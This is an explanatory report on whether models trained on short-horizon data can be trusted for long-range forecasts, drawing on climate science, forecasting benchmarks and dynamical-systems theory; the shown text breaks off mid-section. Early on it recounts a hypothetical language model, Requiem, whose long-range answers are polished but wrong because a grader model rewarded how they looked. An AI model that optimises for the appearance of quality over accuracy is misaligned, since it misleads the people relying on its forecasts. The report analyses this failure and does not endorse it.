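# Can long-range predictions be trusted when a model has learned only from short-range data?

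## The question, and why the outcomes come too late to check

A forecast can eventually be checked against what happens. Machine learning has made some forecasts easy to produce and very good, mostly those about the near future, because that is where the training data is. A program that predicts the next six hours of weather can learn from decades of six-hour steps, each with a known result. But many decisions, such as where to build a sea wall or whether to adopt a policy that must still work in ten years, depend on the more distant future, for which results arrive slowly and rarely. So people use models trained on short-range data to make long-range predictions. This report is about when those predictions can be trusted.

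*Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 post by Arun on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical failure set in August 2032. A language model called Requiem has spent months producing excellent forecasts one and two weeks ahead, and even at one month it beats the best human forecasters. During training, its developers could reward it for accuracy only on questions that resolved within about a month. A second model graded its longer forecasts immediately, based on how good they looked. Somebody then asks Requiem about the presidential election in November. Its answer is more polished than its one-week forecasts but turns out to be wrong, even on intermediate questions where its record suggests it should have done better.

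According to Arun, Requiem had the ability all along, but training never rewarded it for using that ability on distant questions. His proposed remedy is to have the model forecast its own later forecasts, one short step at a time. But the model may simply be good at forecasting one month ahead and bad at forecasting three. In August, nobody can tell from reading the answer whether it reflects either of these failures or is a good forecast.

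Some forecasts take much longer than three months to check. In *ForecastBench*, a real and ongoing test, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) ask questions such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. For each question they collect eight probabilities, for dates 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days away, and they score each one when its date arrives. The test began in 2024, so the one-year dates have started to come due, the three-year dates will start in 2027, and the first ten-year forecasts can be scored in 2034.

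### What a long forecast can get right

The *horizon* of a prediction, or its lead time, is the time between when someone makes it and when someone can check it. In *short-horizon training*, every scored prediction resolves soon after the model makes it. *Transfer* means that a model trained this way also has skill at long horizons.

A model can predict a distant date in two ways. In a *rollout*, it predicts one short step, takes its own prediction as the new starting point, and repeats. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write the lead time as τ = nΔt, where Δt is the length of a step and n the number of steps. With six-hour steps, a ten-year rollout takes about 14,600 of them, and the model receives real weather measurements only at the start. A *direct forecast* jumps to the distant date without predicting the states in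 between. For example, a language model can put 30% on an event in 2034 without first predicting what 2027 will look like. A direct forecast avoids the chain of errors, but training a model to make ten-year jumps requires ten-year outcomes, which are missing, while training one for rollouts requires only data on short steps.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, so if a forecaster says 70% and the event doesn't happen, that alone doesn't show the forecaster made a mistake.

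"Can the forecast be trusted?" is also too vague, because a long forecast can be right in one way and wrong in another. Suppose a model has learned to predict the next six hours of weather, and someone runs it forward twenty years.

- Will it rain in London on 14 July 2046? Getting this right takes *trajectory accuracy*, which means getting the actual sequence of states right.
- How many wet days does a London July have on average, and how often does one pass with hardly any rain? These are *long-run statistics*, the averages, spread and frequencies that a system shows over a long time.
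- How does the number of wet days change if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles? That is the *response to changed conditions*.

A forecaster can get the statistics of the weather right without being able to predict a particular day or the effect of a change in carbon dioxide. For example, one who looks up the historical frequency of rain in July and repeats it every day will give accurate statistics in a stable climate, but can't tell whether it will rain on the 14th or how carbon dioxide would affect the frequency. Beucler and colleagues stress that climate projection aims to estimate how the statistics shift when greenhouse gases, aerosols or land use change, which is different from forecasting the weather on a particular day decades ahead.

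Beucler and colleagues note that most AI climate models that work by rollout learn by minimising their error over a few days, while people judge them on the statistics of runs that last years or decades. A lower error over a few days does not guarantee a smaller bias in the simulated climate or a more accurate response to climate change. So even an outstanding short-range record leaves two of the three questions about London unanswered.

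### Why waiting does not solve it

The obvious way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future, wait, and score the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this the gold standard and point out that it can take months or years. The wait is trivial for a one-hour forecast, but a ten-year forecast takes ten years to score, and by then the score may no longer apply to anything.

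Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, describe how developers improve weather models by issuing a forecast, comparing it with what happened, fixing the model and repeating the cycle. Climate models inherited their atmospheric parts from weather forecasting and have benefited from this cycle, but it only confirms processes that play out quickly. For slow processes, such as deep ocean circulation, ice sheets and the carbon cycle, developers retire a model long before they can check the forecasts they care about.

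Leonard Smith, who co-wrote that paper, later generalized the contrast. In what Smith (2012) calls the "weather-like" case, forecasters have a large archive of forecasts paired with outcomes, and a model stays in use for far longer than the lead time of its forecasts. In the "climate-like" case, the archive is small at best and the model's lifetime is much shorter than the lead time. The distinction applies to forecasts on any subject, and a language model asked about the year 2034 is firmly in the climate-like case. When Karger and colleagues ran their first round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo counted as state of the art, and the makers of both have already moved on to newer systems. By the time the ten-year scores from that round arrive, these two models will be long out of date. Anyone who wants to apply the scores to the models of 2034 has to assume that skill carries over from one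 generation of models to the next, which is a further extrapolation.

Stainforth and colleagues argue that even if a climate forecasting system were known to be reliable for the whole twentieth century, it would have no demonstrated reliability for the twenty-first, because rising greenhouse gases are taking the climate into a state that nobody has observed. This makes climate forecasting extrapolation, whereas weather forecasting is closer to interpolation because tomorrow's weather usually resembles past weather on record.

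This standard is severe, and arguably too severe if it is read to mean that past success counts for nothing, since the same laws of physics govern past and future climates. The authors relax it for global mean temperature, because much simpler calculations of the planet's energy balance give answers consistent with the big models. But in 2007 they considered the question open for almost every other quantity and for regional detail. Nearly two decades later, Beucler and colleagues still write that nobody can verify physics-based models against unobserved climates.

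### Counting the evidence

The 46 years from 1979 to 2024, over which one current comparison runs AI climate models, contain about 403,000 separate one-hour outcomes but only four separate ten-year ones, with six years left over. In general, a record of length T holds at most T/h non-overlapping windows of length h, so this limit is inversely proportional to the prediction horizon h. The limit falls by a factor of almost 90,000 between an hour and a decade.

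Four outcomes provide very little evidence about a forecaster's calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to one event in each of the four decades, and two of the events happen. That result would occur 26% of the time if the forecaster were perfectly calibrated and 35% of the time if the "70%" events really happened 40% of the time, so it barely distinguishes good calibration from serious overconfidence. If the outcomes are independent and the true frequency is p, the frequency observed over n outcomes has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For p = 0.7, that is 23 percentage points with four outcomes and about half a point with 8,760.

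The count of 8,760 outcomes a year is too generous because hourly outcomes are far from independent, since a wet hour tends to follow a wet hour. But even on the crude assumption that the weather produces something new only every five days, the 46 years would still contain more than 3,300 short-range outcomes, compared with four decades.

Another way to get more test windows is to let the decades overlap. Starting a new window every January gives 37 ten-year windows instead of four. But 1979–1988 and 1980–1989 share nine of their ten years, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which temporarily cooled the planet, falls into ten of the 37 windows. A model that handles that eruption well gets credit ten times for one success. Starting a window every hour would add many more windows but no new decades, just as measuring more often does not make a record longer.

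Another option is to ask many different questions about the same decade. This helps more, but less than the number of questions suggests. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the newer format of ForecastBench, which releases 500 new questions every two weeks. Half of them are built from data series and have horizons of up to 3,650 days, which gives about 6,500 questions a year with a ten-year date. But nearly all of the forecasts cover the same ten years, so a single war or recession in that period would shift many of the answers together. The paper also cautions that forecasts for different dates can be dependent even when an analyst counts them as separate questions.

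Forecasts that have already come due can be checked without waiting, but they are scarce. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, looked for them and found few resolved questions with horizons beyond five years on the forecasting site Metaculus. It found more on PredictionBook, a site whose records went back 13 years.

### What a model knows and nobody can check

In 2020, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a more general form of this problem, which he called inaccessible information. Accessible facts are ones people can check, so they can train a model to report them. A model may well have inferred other facts internally because they help it predict the checkable ones, but there is no straightforward way to train it to report those truthfully. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, an essay that restates the argument, repeats his examples. What Alice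 will say is accessible, but what she is thinking is not. What will happen tomorrow is also accessible, but what will happen in a year may not be, depending on whether models transfer to long horizons.

Long-range forecasts differ slightly from the rest of this family because they can eventually be checked. Next year's events will be in the newspapers, whereas nobody can ever look up what Alice was thinking. But the outcomes are known only after the forecast has stopped being useful.

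Christiano saw transfer as the only option, and he was openly unsure whether it works. The hopeful argument is that if the simplest model that predicts tomorrow well is an accurate simulation of the underlying process, the same simulation should keep working when run for longer. His essay gives the example of a world with machine learning but without Newton, where people train a network on the positions of the planets over a few hundred days and it goes on to predict them accurately many days ahead. He suggests that the network has presumably discovered Newtonian mechanics in some sense, since that is surely the most compact way to predict the planets far into the future.

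One of the essay's readers objected that good predictions are weak evidence that a model has found the real law, because people in ancient times predicted positions in the sky with no theory of gravity. The objection seems right, and the short record weakens the evidence further. A few hundred days is less than one orbit of Mars, which takes 687 days, and only a few percent of one orbit of Saturn, which takes about 29 years. Over that period, a smooth curve fitted to Saturn's recent path could do about as well as the law of gravitation. The two would eventually give different predictions, but no one could have told from the training data which of them the network had learned.

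Even if what a model learns from short-range data does transfer to long-range predictions, people using those predictions also need a way to know that it does. If a correct ten-year forecast looks just like an incorrect one, someone with the correct forecast has no more reason to trust it than someone with the incorrect one.

People have ways of testing a ten-year forecast without waiting ten years, so trust in long-range predictions doesn't depend entirely on whether what a model learned from short-range data transfers to them.

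### Checks that do not need the future

The most familiar way to test long-range predictions without waiting for the outcomes is the *backtest*, which climate scientists call a hindcast. It is a forecast of a past event made only with what people knew beforehand, so researchers can score it immediately. For example, they can give a model the state of the world at the end of 1994, have it predict 2004, and compare the prediction with what happened. This measures ten-year skill directly instead of inferring it from skill at one hour.

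Because the outcomes come too late to check, we have to infer how well a long-range prediction will perform from how earlier predictions did. Otto, Ferro and colleagues (2013) argue in *On judging the credibility of climate predictions* that judging a prediction's credibility means predicting how well it will perform. Past performance supports that judgment when the new prediction belongs to the same class as the old ones, meaning that we have no reason to expect any one of them to do better than another. Tomorrow's weather forecast plausibly belongs in the same class as last month's forecasts. The case is weaker for a climate forecast, partly because greenhouse gas concentrations in the coming decades will differ a lot from those in the decades we can test.

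A backtest also assumes that the forecaster doesn't know the outcome, but knowledge of the outcome can influence a forecast in many ways. Climate modelers lived through the decades on which they test their models, and may have tuned the models to match them. Data can also be revised later. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, so a backtest on the corrected figures would use numbers that no investor had at the time. A language model may also have already read about the outcome it is asked to predict.

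The choice of questions can also leak answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because the traveller needs a known answer to grade the prediction, and nobody in 2035 could yet know that the answer was no. The same leak occurs when somebody builds a backtest from questions that have already resolved, some of them before their deadline. Keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the test prevents this. That rule is restrictive for long horizons, because a ten-year question qualifies only if somebody could have asked it at least ten years ago.

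In a stricter backtest, developers hold back a whole decade, perhaps by training on 1979–2014 and not touching 2015–2024 until the model is finished. This blocks the crudest leaks, but it produces only one ten-year outcome. If a team tries twenty versions of a model and releases the one that does best on the held-back decade, it has used that decade to choose the model, so the decade is no longer an independent test. Stainforth and colleagues make the same point about data on past climates, which had already guided the development of the models later tested against that data.

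Testing a model on a decade withheld from its training data tells us little about how well it predicts the response to changed conditions, even when the test is run properly. Beucler and colleagues point out that the historical record contains only one run of the slow response to human influence. The influences changed together during that run, so a model could attribute some of the warming to the wrong cause and still get 2015–2024 right, as long as the causes kept changing together. The error would show up only when the model was used to predict what happens if one cause changes and the others don't.

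People turn to simulations for that question. An *emulator* is a learned model that imitates a physical system or a physics-based simulation of it. When the target is a simulation, researchers can run it for as many centuries as their computing budget allows, double the carbon dioxide, or change one influence while holding the rest fixed, and compare the emulator with the simulation each time. No other check described here can test a response to conditions that have never occurred. But it tests, in the words of Beucler and colleagues, "fidelity to the reference, not to Earth". The climate models in CMIP6, a large international comparison, disagree about how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, so an emulator that matched one of them perfectly would contradict some of the others.

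Forecasting tournaments also use a substitute for outcomes that aren't yet known. Until a prediction-market question resolves, Karger and colleagues score a forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. They argue that crowds tend towards the truth as the resolution date approaches, which is reasonable for a question that closes next week. Years before that date, though, the crowd's forecast is itself an unchecked long-range prediction.

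None of these checks is conclusive, and Stainforth and colleagues think they are far better for finding a model's defects than for justifying trust in it. If a model fails to reproduce the past, it has a defect worth fixing, but success justifies only a limited kind of confidence. Otto and colleagues are more willing to rely on limited evidence. They argue that even a handful of similar past predictions gives a rough idea of how the next one will do, and that this can be very informative if the result differs sharply from what people expected.

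They also propose a way to use evidence from predictions that are *not* similar to the ones we care about. Let F(s) be the probability that a randomly chosen forecast from a class we can test has an error no larger than s, and let F′(s) be the same probability for the class we care about. If the second class is harder, then F′(s) < F(s) for every s. For example, suppose 60% of a model's one-year temperature forecasts land within half a degree. If its ten-year forecasts are harder, fewer than 60% of them will come that close, and we can know this without waiting ten years. This gives an upper limit on how much to trust the model. To get a lower limit, we would have to judge that the long-range forecasts are easier.

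A long-range prediction may be easier than a short-range one if it is about an average. Whether it rains in London on 14 July 2046 is certainly harder to predict than whether it rains there tomorrow. But the average July temperature over the 2040s may be easier to predict to within a degree than next Tuesday's temperature, because averaging smooths out most of the day-to-day variation.

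## Theory: how small errors grow over many steps

In a rollout, an error in the first step feeds into every later step. Whether it grows or shrinks along the way depends on whether the system amplifies or dampens small differences.

### The standard bound

Let F be the true rule that takes a system's state at one step to its state at the next, and let G be the rule a model has learned. Let x(t) be the true state after t steps, y(t) the predicted state, and E(t) the distance between them. The prediction starts from the true state, so E(0) = 0.

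The bound needs two assumptions. First, given any true state, the model predicts the next state with an error of at most e. Second, the distance between two outputs of G is at most L times the distance between their inputs.

After one more step, the true state is F(x(t)) and the predicted state is G(y(t)). It helps to compare both with G(x(t)), which is what the model would have predicted from the true state. The distance from G(y(t)) to G(x(t)) is at most L·E(t), because the same rule acts on two inputs that are E(t) apart. The distance from G(x(t)) to F(x(t)) is at most e. Adding the two gives

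E(t+1) ≤ L·E(t) + e.

So the error is at most e after one step, Le + e after two, and L²e + Le + e after three. After T steps,

E(T) ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply eT if L is exactly 1. *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on planning with learned models, proves the bound in this form. Here is what it gives for a model with e = 0.001:

| Stretching factor L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
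|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 1.16 | 138 |

With L = 0.9 the error never exceeds e/(1 − L) = 0.01, even after a million steps, because old errors shrink as fast as the model adds new ones. With L = 1.1 the bound passes 1 at step 49 and reaches 138 at step 100, which makes it useless for a quantity that only ranges from 0 to 1.

Cutting the single-step error e tenfold, to 0.0001, only delays the point where the bound passes 1 from step 49 to step 73. Over a very long rollout, even slight stretching makes the bound very large. With e = 0.001 and L = 1.001, the bound reaches about 2.2 million after the 14,600 steps of a ten-year weather run.

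### Why the bound is a worst case

The bound describes the worst case, in which every step makes the largest allowed error, each error points in the direction the rule stretches most, and the rule stretches by the full factor L throughout the rollout. Real errors partly cancel. With L = 1, a hundred errors of 0.001 in the same direction add up to 0.1, but if each is equally likely to point either way, they typically add up to about 0.01. The direction of an error also matters. *Widening the Time Horizon* (Zhuang, Almeida and colleagues) points out that in a chaotic system, a small error in one direction can end up exponentially larger than an error that started out bigger but pointed in another. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) extends the bound to systems with randomness and shows that it is tight when the model is deterministic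 and linear, though most interesting systems are not linear.

L is also hard to measure, because the largest stretch may occur at a state that nobody tested. Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, estimate the stretching by running pairs of starting states through 20 steps of a learned model and recording how much farther apart they end up. They report the value that 95% of the pairs stay below, and they state that this guarantees nothing about the remaining pairs. In their models of CartPole, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, the value stayed around 3, or about 6% stretching per step. It stayed there even when a change in training lowered the 20-step prediction error, so L alone does not determine how wrong a rollout will be.

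One can also derive the bound by considering what the true system would do from the predicted state, rather than what the model would predict from the true state. The formula is the same, but L now describes how much the *true* system stretches differences, and e limits the model's error at the states that its own rollout visits. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this version. Asadi and colleagues show that the smaller of the two values of L applies if the model is accurate to within e everywhere.

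That condition is hard to meet. A developer can measure one-step error on held-out data, which contains only states that the real system visited. If a rollout drifts to states that the real system never visits, the measured e no longer bounds the model's error there.

### Lyapunov time

L is the largest stretch found anywhere, while the *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, measures the average rate of stretching along a typical path. If two states start a tiny distance d apart, they are about d·exp(λt) apart after a time t, as long as the distance remains small. Small differences die out if λ is negative and grow exponentially if it is positive, which is the mark of chaos. The *Lyapunov time*, 1/λ, is how long a small difference takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

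The standard example is the system that Edward Lorenz published in 1963, a drastically simplified model of convection in the atmosphere. Its state is three numbers that change according to

x′ = 10(y − x), y′ = x(28 − z) − y, z′ = xy − (8/3)z.

The path circles one of two lobes an irregular number of times, crosses to the other, and eventually comes back. Zhuang and colleagues give the model's largest Lyapunov exponent as about 0.906, so its Lyapunov time is about 1.1 model time units.

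An error of one millionth therefore reaches order one after ln(1,000,000)/0.906 ≈ 15 time units, when the forecast is no better than a random guess at where on the lobes the system is. Making the model a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast horizon by ln(1,000)/0.906 ≈ 7.6 time units, and another thousandfold improvement adds another 7.6. Each extension of the same length requires multiplying the accuracy by the same factor.

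Even a forecaster who had the exact Lorenz equations would lose track of the system after the same 15 units if they measured the initial state with an error of one millionth, so this limit isn't a defect of models trained on short-range data. A direct forecast has the same limit, because the function it has to learn turns a difference of one millionth in the input into a difference of order one in the output, and no realistic amount of data is enough to determine a function that steep.

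A developer can't avoid the problem by building a model with a small L, either. If the true system amplifies differences, a model that doesn't amplify them must get some single steps wrong.

### Why lost trajectories need not mean lost statistics

Two exact solutions of the Lorenz equations that start a millionth apart may well be on different lobes after about 15 time units. But over thousands of time units, both spend half their time on each lobe and have the same average z and the same spread around it. For systems of this kind, the long-run average of any ordinary quantity is the same from almost every starting point. So a predicted trajectory can become completely inaccurate while its long-run statistics stay exactly right.

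Besides starting from a slightly wrong point, a learned model applies a slightly wrong rule at every step. The argument then depends on a property called *shadowing*. In certain well-behaved chaotic systems, any path that a slightly wrong rule produces stays close, for all time, to a path that the true rule would produce from a slightly different start. In the London example, a model with this property would get the weather on 14 July 2046 wrong, but its twenty years of generated weather would closely match a history that the real atmosphere could have had.

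### Why accurate steps do not guarantee the statistics

Many systems are not so well behaved. A simple example is the logistic map, which takes a number x between 0 and 1 to rx(1 − x), where r is a constant. Suppose the true value of r is 3.82 and a model has learned 3.83. For the same x, the two rules give results that differ by 0.01·x(1 − x). This is at most 0.0025, because x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, so the model is excellent by the usual one-step test.

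Start both at x = 0.5. With r = 3.83, the values run 0.958, 0.156, 0.504, 0.957, 0.156, 0.504, and they settle into a permanent cycle of 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. With r = 3.82, the run begins in much the same way, with 0.955, 0.164, 0.524, 0.953, 0.172, 0.544. After six steps the two runs differ by only 0.04. (The error bound, with L = 3.83, has by then reached 2.8, nearly three times the whole range of x, which gives an idea of how pessimistic it can be.)

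But with r = 3.82, each set of three values differs a little more from the set before it. By the twelfth step x is at 0.736, far from all three values in the cycle. It stays near 0.736 for several steps, then moves away and continues chaotically. Of its first 20 values, eight lie between 0.6 and 0.9. Someone who used the learned model to estimate how often x falls in that range would conclude that, in the long run, it never does.

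The cause is a threshold at r = 1 + √8 ≈ 3.828, where the stable cycle of three first appears. This threshold lies between the two values, so an error of about a quarter of a percent in r is enough to cross it. Its closeness cannot be inferred from the size of the one-step error.

What would have to be true for accurate steps to give accurate statistics? Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, prove a theorem that answers this for one class of models. Its conditions, in plain words, are these:

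- At the states that its own rollout visits, the model must get the next state nearly right, and it must also get the *slopes* nearly right, meaning how the next state changes when the current one changes slightly.
- The true system must have the shadowing property, so that some true path stays close to the rollout.
- That true path must be typical. A chaotic system also has rare paths with unusual averages, and a rollout that follows one of those will have unusual averages too.

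If all these conditions hold with high probability over the starting state, the rollout's long-run statistics are close to the true ones with high probability.

The condition on slopes clearly matters in practice. Park and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 points from the Lorenz system, with steps of 0.01 time units. Some networks learned only to match the motion at each point, and the best of these had an average error below 5%. Others learned to match its slopes as well. The researchers then measured roughly how far, on average, the points in each model's long-run distribution would have to move to turn it into the true one. Without slopes, this distance was 19.0 for the simplest kind of network, a large miss in a system where x ranges over about 40 units, but a residual network came fairly close, at 1.36. With slopes, the distances were 0.68 and 0.14.

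That experiment should worry anyone who judges a model by its short-range behaviour. The networks trained without slopes still got the Lorenz system's positive Lyapunov exponent about right, so their predictions diverged from the true path at about the right rate. But they produced the wrong statistics. They also got the negative exponent wrong, which describes how quickly the system pulls stray states back towards its usual range.

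The other two conditions are harder to satisfy, or even to check. In the logistic example, the slopes of the two rules differ by at most 0.01, so the model that learned r = 3.83 gets the slopes nearly right and still fails. Park and colleagues found the same in a variant of the tent map, another one-dimensional chaotic rule, which they chose because its shadowing paths tend to be atypical. Their networks learned its steps and slopes accurately but got its statistics wrong. But matching slopes generally worked for the systems they tested, even though most fall outside the ideal class for which mathematicians have proved shadowing. The theorem's conditions are sufficient, but often seem not to be needed. Whether shadowing paths are typical depends on the true system, so a developer who knows the system only through data can't check this directly.

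### Training on longer stretches

If accurate single steps don't guarantee good long rollouts, an obvious response is to train on longer rollouts. The developer has the model roll out for some time T and scores all the states along the way, rather than only the next one. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) analyses the effects of this approach.

One paper compares two versions of a model, one trained on rollouts of length T₁ and the other on longer rollouts of length T₂. Almost by definition, each version has the lower error at the length it was trained on. The paper divides the extra error of the short-trained version at long range by the extra error of the long-trained version at short range. It proves that this ratio scales as exp(λ(T₂ − T₁)) in chaotic systems, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and in proportion to T₂ − T₁ in systems that repeat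 a fixed cycle. With the Lorenz system's exponent, lengthening the training rollouts by five time units would multiply the ratio by about 90, so training on long rollouts transfers to short-range prediction far better than the reverse.

The same exponential growth makes long rollouts hard to learn from. Training adjusts the model's parameters to move downhill on a surface whose height is the error. Aceituno and colleagues prove that the number of peaks and dips along a line between two points on this surface also grows like exp(λT). The surface is smooth and easy to descend at short horizons, but at long horizons it is so uneven that the local slope gives little information about where the good solutions lie. In the limit of infinite T, the surface becomes a fractal.

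If both results are right, the best training horizon should lie somewhere in between, and in the experiments it did. The experiments used networks trained on the Lorenz system, a double pendulum, a simple cycle and a model of a food web. In all four, the error at a given range first fell and then rose as the training horizon grew. The best horizon was longer than one step and rarely the same as the test range. The same pattern appeared in three more realistic datasets: simulated weather, measured sea surface temperatures and Amazon's share price. These tests covered only five steps, which is 100 minutes for the simulated weather and 50 days for the sea temperatures, so they fall far short of testing predictions over decades.

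Direct tests of the predicted ratio gave less clear results. The ratio rose with the gap between the horizons in all four systems, and the rise looked exponential for the pendulum and the food web. For the Lorenz system, the paper describes the result as "somewhat inconclusive". One difficulty is that the theory compares the best parameters at each horizon, while an experiment can only compare the parameters that training finds, which may not be the best.

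Two of the assumptions limit how reassuring the theory is. The proofs require records that cover everything the system does and are long enough to train at each horizon, so someone with data on short steps alone can't apply the remedy. The proofs also assume the system is fully observed and free of randomness. In the food-web model, the authors confirm that noise limits how long a training rollout is worth using.

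The disadvantage of short training disappears when the data contain no noise and the model has exactly the right form, with only a few unknown constants left to fit. The true constants then give zero error at every horizon, so a model trained on single steps is as good at long range as one trained on long rollouts, and it is easier to train. This is the hopeful case in Christiano's planetary example, where the network has found Newton's laws. Aceituno and colleagues show how the disadvantage grows when the model has found only an approximation.

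### Regimes that the data never visited

So far we have assumed that the system keeps moving through the same range of states as in the training data. Some systems can settle into several different long-run behaviours, depending on where they start. For example, a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys always comes to rest in one of them. The set of starting points that lead to a particular valley is that valley's *basin*. If every path in the training data ends in the left valley, can a model learn that the right one exists?

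Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, prove that if a model can represent any smooth law of motion, infinitely many of those laws fit the observed basin perfectly but are wrong by at least some fixed amount elsewhere. The only exception is when a single path would eventually explore the whole unseen region. More data from the observed basin can't rule out these laws, because they all agree there.

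They also prove a positive result, but it requires knowing much more about the law in advance. Suppose the developer can list possible terms, such as x, x² and xy, and the true law is a weighted sum of terms on the list. Then one path from one basin is generally enough to determine the law everywhere, unless the path itself satisfies an equation made from those terms. For example, if the only observed path runs round the circle x² + y² = 1, then x² + y² − 1 is zero everywhere on it. Adding a multiple of that quantity to the law changes nothing on the path but changes the law everywhere else, so the data can't rule out the altered law. The guarantee also fails if the list lacks a term that the true law needs.

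The experiments were consistent with the pessimistic theorem. Göring and colleagues trained three common types of model on the Duffing system, a standard oscillator with two resting points, using paths from only one basin. All three types reproduced that basin and failed in the other. The researchers then continued training networks that already predicted both basins correctly, using data from only one. The error in the other basin rose about twentyfold, while the error in the training basin hardly changed. A model can therefore lose most of its accuracy in an unseen regime without a visible change in the scores its developers monitor.

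A model can sometimes learn about a regime that is absent from its training data. In *Learning Beyond Experience*, Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) used a reservoir computer, a network with fixed random connections in which training adjusts only the final layer. They trained it on ten paths from one basin of the Duffing system. It predicted a second resting point in the right place and correctly sorted most starting points between the two basins. They also tried a pendulum that swings over three magnets and can come to rest above any of them. When all the training paths ended at the same magnet, the network predicted the right magnet for 67% of new starts, compared with 47% for simply guessing the nearest magnet.

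This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows that some laws fit the data and fail elsewhere, but leaves open whether training will pick one. Norton and colleagues suggest that their fitting method favours simple laws, and that the simple law happened to be the right one. The success also depended on which states the training paths covered. The network generalised when the paths started far from the resting points and passed through a wide range of states on the way in. When the researchers chose starting points from a narrower range around the centre, the network missed the second resting point, at about x = 3.16, and predicted one near x = 1.1 that doesn't exist.

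Whether a model generalises to an unseen regime depends on the assumptions built into it and on the range of its training data. We can't tell from its fit to those data whether it will generalise. The same reasoning applies to how the climate responds to changed conditions, if we count the carbon dioxide level as part of the climate's state. Many laws give the same predictions for every six-hour step in the modern record but different predictions for a doubled carbon dioxide level, and a model trained only on those steps may have learned any of them.

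## Theory: slow processes that short records barely show

Long-range predictions can also fail in simple, non-chaotic systems that never leave the range of the training data. The cause is a *slow variable*, a quantity that barely changes within one training step but determines the long-range outcome. Because it changes so little, a model can get it wrong or leave it out with almost no effect on its short-range score.

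### A drift hidden in noise

Suppose a quantity changes each day by a constant 0.01, called the *drift*, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. This system is not chaotic, because two copies that start a small distance apart and receive the same noise stay that distance apart.

A forecaster who always predicts "no change" has a mean squared error of 1 + 0.01² = 1.0001 at one day. Knowing the drift exactly would lower it to 1, an improvement of about 0.01%. Over h days, the drift adds 0.01h, while the noise partly cancels and typically adds about √h. After 100 days the drift has contributed 1 and the noise about 10. After 10,000 days, or about 27 years, each has contributed about 100, and after that the drift contributes more.

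One-day scores are impractical for choosing between a forecaster who knows the drift and one who ignores it. Their squared errors differ by 0.0001 on average, but the difference varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.02. It takes 40,000 days of testing, about 110 years, for the average difference to be as large as its standard error.

Estimating the drift directly takes a shorter record, but still a long one. The natural estimate from a record of n days is the total change divided by n, which has a standard error of 1/√n per day. With one year of data, the standard error is 0.052, about five times the drift. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 10,000 days.

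### Why finer sampling does not help

Recording the quantity every minute instead of every day doesn't make the estimate of the drift more precise. The estimate is the last value minus the first, divided by the length of the record, so the readings in between don't affect it. The 365 daily changes become 525,600 one-minute changes, which is 1,440 times as many examples, but each carries 1/1,440 as much information about the drift. The standard error is still 0.052 per day.

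Scoring the model on longer steps doesn't solve this problem either. Over 100-day steps, the drift accounts for about 1% of the mean squared change instead of 0.01%, so it is easier to see in each example, but the record contains only a hundredth as many non-overlapping examples.

Finer sampling does improve the estimate of the noise's size. A year of daily data gives its standard deviation to within about 4%, and a year of minute-by-minute data to within about 0.1%. Someone with the minute-byminute data can therefore know almost perfectly how uncertain tomorrow is and still not know whether the quantity is rising or falling in the long run.

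Investors have the same difficulty with shares. If annual returns vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a century of returns gives the average only to within about 2 points, even with a record of every trade. Only a longer history would make the estimate more precise, and the older years may have little bearing on the present.

The effect on forecasts is easy to calculate. A forecast h days ahead has two sources of error: the future noise, with variance h, and the error in the estimated drift, which the forecast multiplies by h, giving a variance of h²/n. The standard deviation of the total is √(h + h²/n). With one year of data, this gives:

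| Horizon | From noise alone | From not knowing the drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 30 days | 5.5 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| 1 year | 19 | 19 | 27 |
| 10 years | 60 | 191 | 200 |

The two sources contribute equally when the horizon h equals the record length n. At longer horizons, uncertainty about the drift contributes more.

Accurate short-range forecasts don't show that long-range forecasts will be reliable. Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from one year of data, treats the estimate as exact, and issues 90% intervals based on the noise alone. The intervals contain the outcome almost exactly 90% of the time at one day, but only 38% of the time at ten years.

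In this example, the forecaster who ignores the drift does better at ten years, with a typical error of 71 instead of 200, because the true drift is small. If the drift were 0.1 per day, ignoring it would produce an error of about 370. One year of data is only weak evidence about which drift is the true one, so the choice of method has to depend on outside knowledge.

Real investments show a similar pattern. *Currency Risk in the Long Run* uses two centuries of data on major currencies to examine a strategy of holding foreign long-term bonds. The strategy's risk rises with the horizon, mainly because the predicted future returns are uncertain.

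### A shock that fades, or doesn't

Now suppose that at each step a quantity keeps a fraction a of its value and then receives fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise.

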